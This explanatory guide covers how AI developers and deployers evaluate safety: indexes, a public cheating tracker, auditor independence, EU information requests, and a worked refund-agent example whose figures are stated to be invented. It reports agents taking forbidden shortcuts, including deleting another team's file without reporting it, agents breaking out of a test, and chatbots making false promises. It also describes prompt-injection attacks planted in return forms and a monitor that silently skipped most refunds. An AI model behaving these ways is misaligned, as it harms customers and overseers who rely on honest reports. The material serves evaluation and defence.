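Developers can fairly object that the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a good way to find faults but a poor way to reach a balanced verdict. The reviewers also applied the standards for a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper, and they acknowledge that the paper's gaps reflect the state of the whole field. A harder problem is that a three-month review is too slow for a developer that releases three models in ten weeks, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether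 a faster review is possible. Starting before the model is finished would help, since descriptions of the setting and the oversight often won't change with each release.

### What the indexes count

Few readers can spend four person-months on one document, so many rely on an index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

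No company did better than C+ overall in the 2026 AI Safety Index. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary breaks these grades down by domain.

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
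|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 of 9 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | None |

Of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks. The index urges the other four to do so. Its risk assessment domain is the closest to model evaluation, but it has no domain for testing complete products or for preparedness. The index's short profiles credit only Z.ai, which has no published framework, with incident-response infrastructure.

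The 2025 AI Agent Index, by a group of university researchers, comes closer to system evaluation because it covers 30 deployed agents as well as the companies behind them. It records what each developer had disclosed, based on public information and correspondence, and doesn't give grades. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. These agents date from 2025, so the counts may have changed. Neither index shows how many companies have an incident plan that works.

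Both indexes can reward companies for publishing documents more than for being safe. In the AI Safety Index, information sharing has the most indicators of any domain, the highest grade, and no failures. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with outside testers. About five weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside one of the company's tests. The grade may still have been right, because a company can run many good tests and fail to contain the agents taking them. But it would have badly misled a customer who took it as a grade for preparedness.

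The case for such indexes is that rewarding disclosure makes later checks easier, because outsiders can't check what a company doesn't disclose. The AI Safety Index also considers more than disclosure. For example, it criticises Mistral for weak results on safety benchmarks. But its grades are hard to dispute because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is easier to check because it gives quotations and reasons for all 780 of its scores, one for each company on each criterion. However, it scores the companies' written frameworks rather than their actions.

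### Testing agents through a public tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The cheating test measures how often an agent takes a forbidden shortcut on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

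*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan runs the scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
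| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by chance.

Each result is for a named model release working as an agent in Gray Swan's scenarios. The tracker's main page doesn't give the scaffold, instructions or safeguard settings, so a buyer should ask for these before using a score to shortlist models. The score also depends heavily on the tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but in 34% of runs in the LessWrong experiment described earlier, which used a task designed to elicit cheating.

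Readers also need to check what counts as an attempt. For biological weapons, the tracker gives the chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt, which is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but Gray Swan found that safeguards weakened under sustained pressure, according to Faisal.

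### Inside access

Public tests can't assess models that a company uses only internally, or the monitoring around them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. GovAI wants these assessments to cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. The first two are largely matters of preparedness, which makes this the only kind of outside check aimed mainly at preparedness. GovAI also calls for continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear rules on whom evaluators should alert if they find something serious.

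Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether this approach will produce meaningful oversight. One reason for doubt is that the company still decides which evaluators get access.

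Confidentiality limits what the public learns even from a good audit. Anthropic keeps some information private because criminals could use it and because details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but they also make it easy to hide an embarrassing result, so the terms for publication matter as much as the access. In 2025, OpenAI let outside evaluators publish without its approval after a model's release if they had tested the released model independently, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Such tests need no inside access, so this freedom didn't cover findings that require it. Readers of an audit report need to know who could delete passages before publication and whether the report marks the deletions.

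### Who pays the auditor

Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* is a sales page that offers AI developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan also ranks those developers publicly. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. This removes the most direct conflict, but a company may still hesitate to embarrass a customer.

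The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a set of conditions for independent evaluation called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently left the developer or have a job offer from it, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The most difficult problem is that an evaluator needing an invitation to test the developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

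The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the answer of the large developers that belong to the Forum, which is that outsiders bring skills a developer may lack. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them have worked for a developer, so banning all past ties would exclude much of the available expertise. This scarcity is a good reason for disclosing ties and requiring a waiting period after employment, but it doesn't justify leaving pending job offers out of the check.

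Evaluators who depend on a developer for access sometimes report unwelcome results. SecureBio reported some about GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed the model before release. But outsiders can't tell how many findings evaluators softened or dropped. Contracts could reduce the pressure to do this by fixing the fee and the period of access in advance, so that the developer can't withdraw either because of a bad report. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure further.

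### The AI Office's first requests for information

The European Union's AI Office can request information from developers without an invitation. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the documents were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, so he saw the supervision at first hand but also has an interest in persuading them to prepare.

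According to Mätzler, the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have done the things in the left-hand column of this table. The right-hand column lists the records that, by inference, would prove they did them.

| What the AI Office expects | Record to keep |
|---|---|
| The provider has checked whether its model is general-purpose and whether it has systemic risk | A dated assessment, including the amount of computation used in training |
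| It has drafted the necessary documentation | Every version, linked to the model release it describes |
| It has appointed a representative | The signed mandate, and a contact who can get answers from the engineers |
| It has signed the Code of Practice or complied with its three chapters another way | A list that matches each measure to evidence that the company carried it out |
| If the model has systemic risk, it can answer questions about Article 55 | Test reports with model versions and settings, results of attacks on the model, security measures and incident records |

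Dates are the first thing to check in an organisation's answers. If a company wrote its risk assessment in September 2026 for a model it released in May, the assessment played no part in the decision to release the model.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These matter because a company can answer every question and still leave out what its staff know. The software company behind the shop's chatbot could use the third channel if the laboratory refused to explain its model's limitations. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser on model testing to help it judge technical answers.

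### Companies that define their own terms

Even a truthful answer depends on definitions, which the developer usually chooses. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it affects comparisons. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails the other 50. It scores 50% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures, and 37.5% if the tester leaves them out. Two companies could therefore honestly publish very different scores for equally dangerous models.

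Better measurement can't settle every such choice. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office should publish a list of the points in a model's life when developers make such judgements. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but could still decide as they liked.

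The list would not go out of date as fast as a fixed standard such as a required score. A company could still explain a bad decision clearly and face no consequences, but the list would make it much easier to notice when one company's choices differ from everyone else's. Until something like it exists, a reader can recalculate a score under a different definition if the developer has published the raw counts, and has reason to be suspicious if it hasn't.

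### Ten questions to ask

The answers in the last column should worry the asker even if they are all true, because they suggest that nobody did the work or that the speaker is offering evidence of a different practice.

| | Practice | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model evaluation | Which exact version of the model did you test, and is it the one on sale? | "An earlier version, but it's essentially the same model." |
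| 2 | Model evaluation | What could the model do with its refusals and filters removed? | "It refused every dangerous request." |
| 3 | Model evaluation | What result would have delayed the release, and when did you write that down? | "We looked at all the evidence together at the end." |
| 4 | System evaluation | Which configuration did you test, and what has changed since? | "The model has an excellent system card." |
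| 5 | System evaluation | What harm could the product do if every part worked as designed, and which test covers it? | "We fix any component that fails." |
| 6 | System evaluation | How often did attacks on the complete product succeed, including instructions hidden in material it reads? | "Our filter blocks 95% of attacks." |
| 7 | System evaluation | How many planted mistakes did your human reviewers catch? | "A person approves every action." |
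| 8 | Safety preparedness | Who can switch the product off at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and how long did it take last time they tried? | "Our engineers could do it in minutes." |
| 9 | Safety preparedness | Which planted failure did your monitor last miss? | "We've never had an alert." |
| 10 | Safety preparedness | What was your last near-miss, and what did you change afterwards? | "We haven't had any." |

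## A worked example: a refund agent built on a purchased model

A British retailer wants an AI agent that answers customers and issues refunds. It buys access to a supplier's model and builds the rest of the agent itself, so it is both product builder and deployer. The retailer, the supplier and all numbers about them are invented, but figures credited to a named source are real. Real products of this kind also exist, such as the refund-processing agents that Amazon Web Services now sells (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026).

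| The retailer's business | Invented number |
|---|---|
| Conversations a week | 20,000 |
| Conversations about refunds | 3,000 a week |
| Refunds that customers are due | 2,400 a week |
| Refunds above £60 | 240 a week |
| Most expensive product | £1,200 |

The agent's two most important failures are wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals. In a wrongful refund, the agent pays money that the returns policy doesn't allow, or pays the wrong amount or the wrong person. In a wrongful refusal, it denies a customer money they are due. The retailer is likely to notice wrongful refunds because it loses the money, but it may miss wrongful refusals because only the customer loses money.

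Both are the retailer's responsibility. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority states in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

### Step 1: sort the supplier's results

Suppose the supplier's system card contains the results that Anthropic (2026) published in October for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for high-volume work. The retailer accepts the unfavourable results, and it retests the favourable ones unless its agent adds nothing to what the supplier tested.

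| Result in the card | Can the retailer reuse it? | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| The model could significantly help a person with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Checks that the agent declines requests unrelated to shopping |
| The model does not reach the threshold for novel weapons | Yes, for this exact version | Nothing more, because the agent has no biology tools or data |
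| In tests with tools, attackers who hid instructions in material the model read had a 4.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts | As a known weakness, but not as a rate | Hides instructions in return forms and counts how often they work |
| The model refused 0.33% of legitimate questions about elections | No | Counts how often the agent refuses refunds that are due |
| The model almost never completed a secret harmful task when a monitor could read its reasoning | No | Tests its own monitor, which sees only actions and replies |

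The card has no result for wrongful refunds, so the retailer has to measure these itself.

### Step 2: test the complete agent

Public benchmarks can supply some test cases. *τ²-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, has 114 retail tasks involving requests such as returns, exchanges and cancellations, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026). But an agent that scores well on them may still fail to handle another company's rules. Sierra, which develops these benchmarks, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of its older tasks on the first try. In March 2026, the best model passed only 25.5% of a newer set, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a company's documents. When it had to succeed in all four of four tries to pass a task, its score was 9.3%. A refund agent needs to be consistent because it gets the same requests every day.

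The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in an earlier airline benchmark, including incorrect answers and contradictory policies. The retailer therefore has two employees independently work out the correct outcome of each test.

It writes 1,500 tests based on last year's conversations with its human staff, in the same proportions. Only 225 of them are about refunds, and in 45 of those the customer isn't due one. That is too few to show how the agent copes with people trying to cheat, so the retailer adds 300 attacks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has several cases that it can adapt:

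- Two customer accounts look alike, and the agent must act on the right one.
- A customer's comment claims that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund.
- The user asks for a goodwill credit, but the agent has no tool that can issue one.
- The company's own instructions tell the agent to say that a refused refund is "with Finance", although nobody has sent it there.

The last case exposes a fault in the instructions, which a better model would not fix. The retailer also checks that the agent never shows customers their internal fraud flags. An agent did this in the tests by Baek and colleagues.

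**Scoring.** The retailer borrows a strict rule from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which includes 95 retail tasks. To pass a task, the agent must take the right actions in the right order, give the right reply, leave the records in the right state and do nothing forbidden. Each requirement applies only if the task specifies it.

A grader that reads only the reply can't apply this rule. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a refund desk and inserted one fault at a time into correct runs. In some runs the agent paid the right amount without checking eligibility, so its reply was the same as in the correct run. An AI judge given only the request and the reply flagged runs with this kind of fault no more often than the correct runs they came from. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of 100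 correct runs.

That judge was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The judge always caught one of these promises but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. It was a small, older model, so a current one may do better. The retailer uses a program to check payments, an AI judge to check the steps, and a separate check for promises.

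**Simulated customers.** Tests with AI-simulated customers can make an agent look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also finds that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. So the retailer has its staff play the customer in 200 of the tests and compares the results with those from the rest.

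The first round gives these results, all invented.

| Failure | Times it occurred |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refund in an ordinary test | 0 of 1,500 |
| Refund that was due, paid without an eligibility check | 11 of 176 |
| Wrongful refusal | 4 of 180 |
| Wrongful refund after an attack | 6 of 300 |

The wrongful refusals are the biggest problem for customers. A rate of 4 in 180 would mean about 53 a week, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 21 to 134. In all four cases, the agent overlooked a longer Christmas returns period that covered the presents the customer had bought. The CMA gives a similar mistake as an example of a problem that a business should fix quickly. In the six successful attacks, the agent accepted a customer's written claim that staff had approved the refund.

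The retailer makes both repairs outside the model. The eligibility tool now calculates the deadline, and the payment software blocks any refund the tool hasn't approved. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar check in a benchmark task. A customer who had paid by gift card wanted $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard, which the policy didn't allow. The software blocked the payment and sent the agent the reason, so the agent could correct the payment.

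The retailer then repeats all 1,800 tests, with new wording for the cases that failed, and finds no failures of any of the four kinds.

### Is 40 wrongful refunds a week acceptable?

By the 3/*n* rule, zero wrongful refunds in 1,500 tests leaves an upper bound of about 0.2%, or 40 a week.

Before testing, the retailer decided that the agent would pass only if potential losses stayed below £2,500 a week, even with the failure rate at its upper bound and every wrongful refund as large as the agent could make it. Assuming the largest possible refund is harsh for honest mistakes but sensible for fraud, because someone who finds a trick will use it on the most expensive product. Without a limit on refund size, 40 wrongful refunds of £1,200 each would lose the retailer £48,000 a week, so the agent fails.

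More tests could lower the 40. To pass on tests alone, the retailer would need

*n* = 3 × 20,000 × £1,200 / £2,500 = 28,800

tests without a wrongful refund, or 27,300 more than it has. At £2 each, these would cost £54,600, and the retailer would have to pay for a full set again after each new model version.

A refund limit lowers the £1,200 instead. If the agent can pay no more than £60 by itself, the potential loss falls to 40 × £60 = £2,400, and the agent passes. Staff then have to approve the 240 larger refunds each week. At five minutes each and £18 an hour, this costs £360 a week. The money for the extra tests would cover almost three years of these approvals, so the retailer chooses the limit.

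The payment software enforces the limit. It also has to limit the total refunded to each customer, because otherwise someone could take £1,200 in twenty refunds of £60.

The limit doesn't restrict what the agent promises. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a full-price ticket, and the airline had to honour the invented policy, according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*. In 2026 a car dealer in Toronto honoured a wrong buy-back price from its chatbot, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026).

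*The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that the law takes into account the authority a business led customers to believe its chatbot had, as well as the authority it actually gave the chatbot. The retailer therefore adds a program that holds back any reply containing a refund amount or date that doesn't match the order record.

### Step 3: prepare for the failures that testing missed

An agent that makes one wrongful refund in 1,000 conversations has a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 tests without one (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰). The retailer can estimate what such a failure would cost:

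expected harm before containment = failure rate × uses per day × days until containment × harm per failure

At this rate there are about 20 wrongful refunds a week. With 2,857 conversations a day and £60 per failure, the harm is

- after 2 days: 0.001 × 2,857 × 2 × £60 ≈ £340, from about 6 cases;
- after 60 days: 0.001 × 2,857 × 60 × £60 ≈ £10,300, from about 171 cases.

Testing helps the retailer find and repair faults, which lowers the first factor. Preparedness lowers the third.

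| Expected wrongful refunds (invented) | Contained after 2 days | Contained after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 conversations | 6 | 171 |
| One in 10,000 conversations | 0.6 | 17 |

A retailer that makes its agent ten times more reliable but takes 60 days to notice a fault has more wrongful refunds than one that keeps the less reliable agent and stops it in two days. A retailer needs both reliability and a fast response, because a fast response still leaves the first 6 wrongful refunds and a reliable agent can still fail for months. The refund limit and a gradual launch reduce the other two factors. The limit lowers the harm per failure, and starting with a tenth of the customers lowers the number of uses per day.

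The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate can rise if customers share a trick for getting refunds. If the daily number of wrongful refunds doubled every ten days, the total would still be about 6 after two days but would reach about 2,600 after 60. Containing the failure early therefore matters far more for fraud than for ordinary mistakes.

For the retailer, 60 days is the time until the next stock count, when someone would notice refunds for goods that were never returned. To cut this to two days, the retailer writes a program that runs every night at 2 a.m. and compares each day's refunds with the orders and the warehouse's records. Someone also has to read the alerts at weekends, because if a fault began on Friday evening and nobody looked until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent would have been making wrongful refunds for more than two and a half days.

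The nightly check can't find wrongful refusals, because a refusal leaves no payment to check. An experienced employee therefore reads 50 refused requests a week.

The person on call also needs a way to switch off the refund tool without suspending the whole agent. In July 2026 Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper subscription company, suspended its whole agent after the agent confirmed a price rise that wasn't happening. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) traces the confusion to a typing error in the company's own email. Suspending this retailer's agent would send 20,000 conversations a week to staff, while switching off only the refund tool would send them 3,000. The retailer therefore builds a switch for the refund tool and practises using it.

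### Step 4: the supplier updates the model

On 1 September the supplier announces that it will retire the model on 2 November and offers a newer version. This notice period is realistic, since Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date.

The retailer plans to switch to the new model on 5 October. It then has four weeks to go back to the old model if the new one fails. After 2 November it can't go back, so the response plan needs a different fallback from that date, such as running the agent without the refund tool.

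| Part of the work | What the retailer repeats | Which record changes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's results | Sorts the new system card from the beginning | The list of reused results |
| Ordinary tests and attacks | All 1,800, plus new attacks | The test report and configuration number |
| Refund limit | 40 attempts to exceed it, because the payment software hasn't changed | The date and result of the limit test |
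| Staff approval | Planted errors, because the new model may write more convincing summaries | The reviewers' catch rate |
| Monitoring | Planted wrongful refunds, one a week | The monitor's log |
| Stopping the agent | One use of the switch; the full drill can wait for its usual date | The shutdown record and the response plan |

The 1,800 tests now serve as a regression set, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's term for tests that a team keeps to check later versions. The new model makes no wrongful refunds either. But in 9 of the 1,500 ordinary tests it tells customers that their money will arrive the next day, which the old model never did. The promise check holds back all nine replies. The retailer corrects the instructions, repeats the tests without a failure and releases the result as configuration 5.

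### Step 5: assemble the file for an auditor

An auditor arrives on 30 November. The file contains these documents, with invented dates and results.

| Document | Date | Configuration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted results from the supplier's card | 14 September | 5 | Two results reused without a new test |
| Test report | 1 October | 5 | No wrongful refunds in 1,500 ordinary tests or 300 attacks |
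| Limit test | 1 October | 5 | All 40 attempts blocked |
| Safety case | 2 October | 5 | Losses stay below £2,500 a week, with three open doubts |
| Drill report | 22 August | 3 | Refund tool off 34 minutes after the alert |
| Shutdown record | 2 October | 5 | Refund tool off in 2 minutes |
| Monitor's log | 5 October to 29 November | 5 | All 8 planted refunds caught, no other alerts |

The auditor also needs to know which model and which returns policy were in use on a given day. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives a format for such records. One example includes the model name the software requested, the dated version that ran, the start and end times, and a digital fingerprint of the policy file. If anyone edits the policy later, the fingerprint no longer matches.

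The drill report covers an older configuration, but this is a minor fault because the people and telephone numbers haven't changed and the retailer has tested the switch since the update.

The serious gap is in the monitor's log, which looks like the best evidence of preparedness in the file. The log shows that the nightly program checked about 2,400 refunds a week until 4 October and has checked about 310 a week since then. The payment system's records show that the retailer still pays about 2,400 refunds a week.

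The new model words refund reasons differently, for example "item damaged" where the old one wrote "damaged". The nightly program skips any refund whose reason it doesn't recognise, so it has been skipping 87% of refunds. The planted refunds didn't reveal this because an engineer types them by hand in the old format. The system tests couldn't reveal it either, since the agent was paying the right refunds and the fault was in the program monitoring it.

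The safety case relies on containment within two days, but for most refunds containment again takes until the next stock count. The auditor should ask the retailer to make three changes: an unrecognised reason must set off an alert, the program must compare its count every night with the payment system's, and the test agent must produce the planted refunds itself.

The retailer must also check the roughly 16,700 refunds that the program skipped, and it finds 13 wrongful ones. At a rate of one wrongful refund per 1,000 conversations, those eight weeks would have included about 160, and the monitor would have missed most of them.
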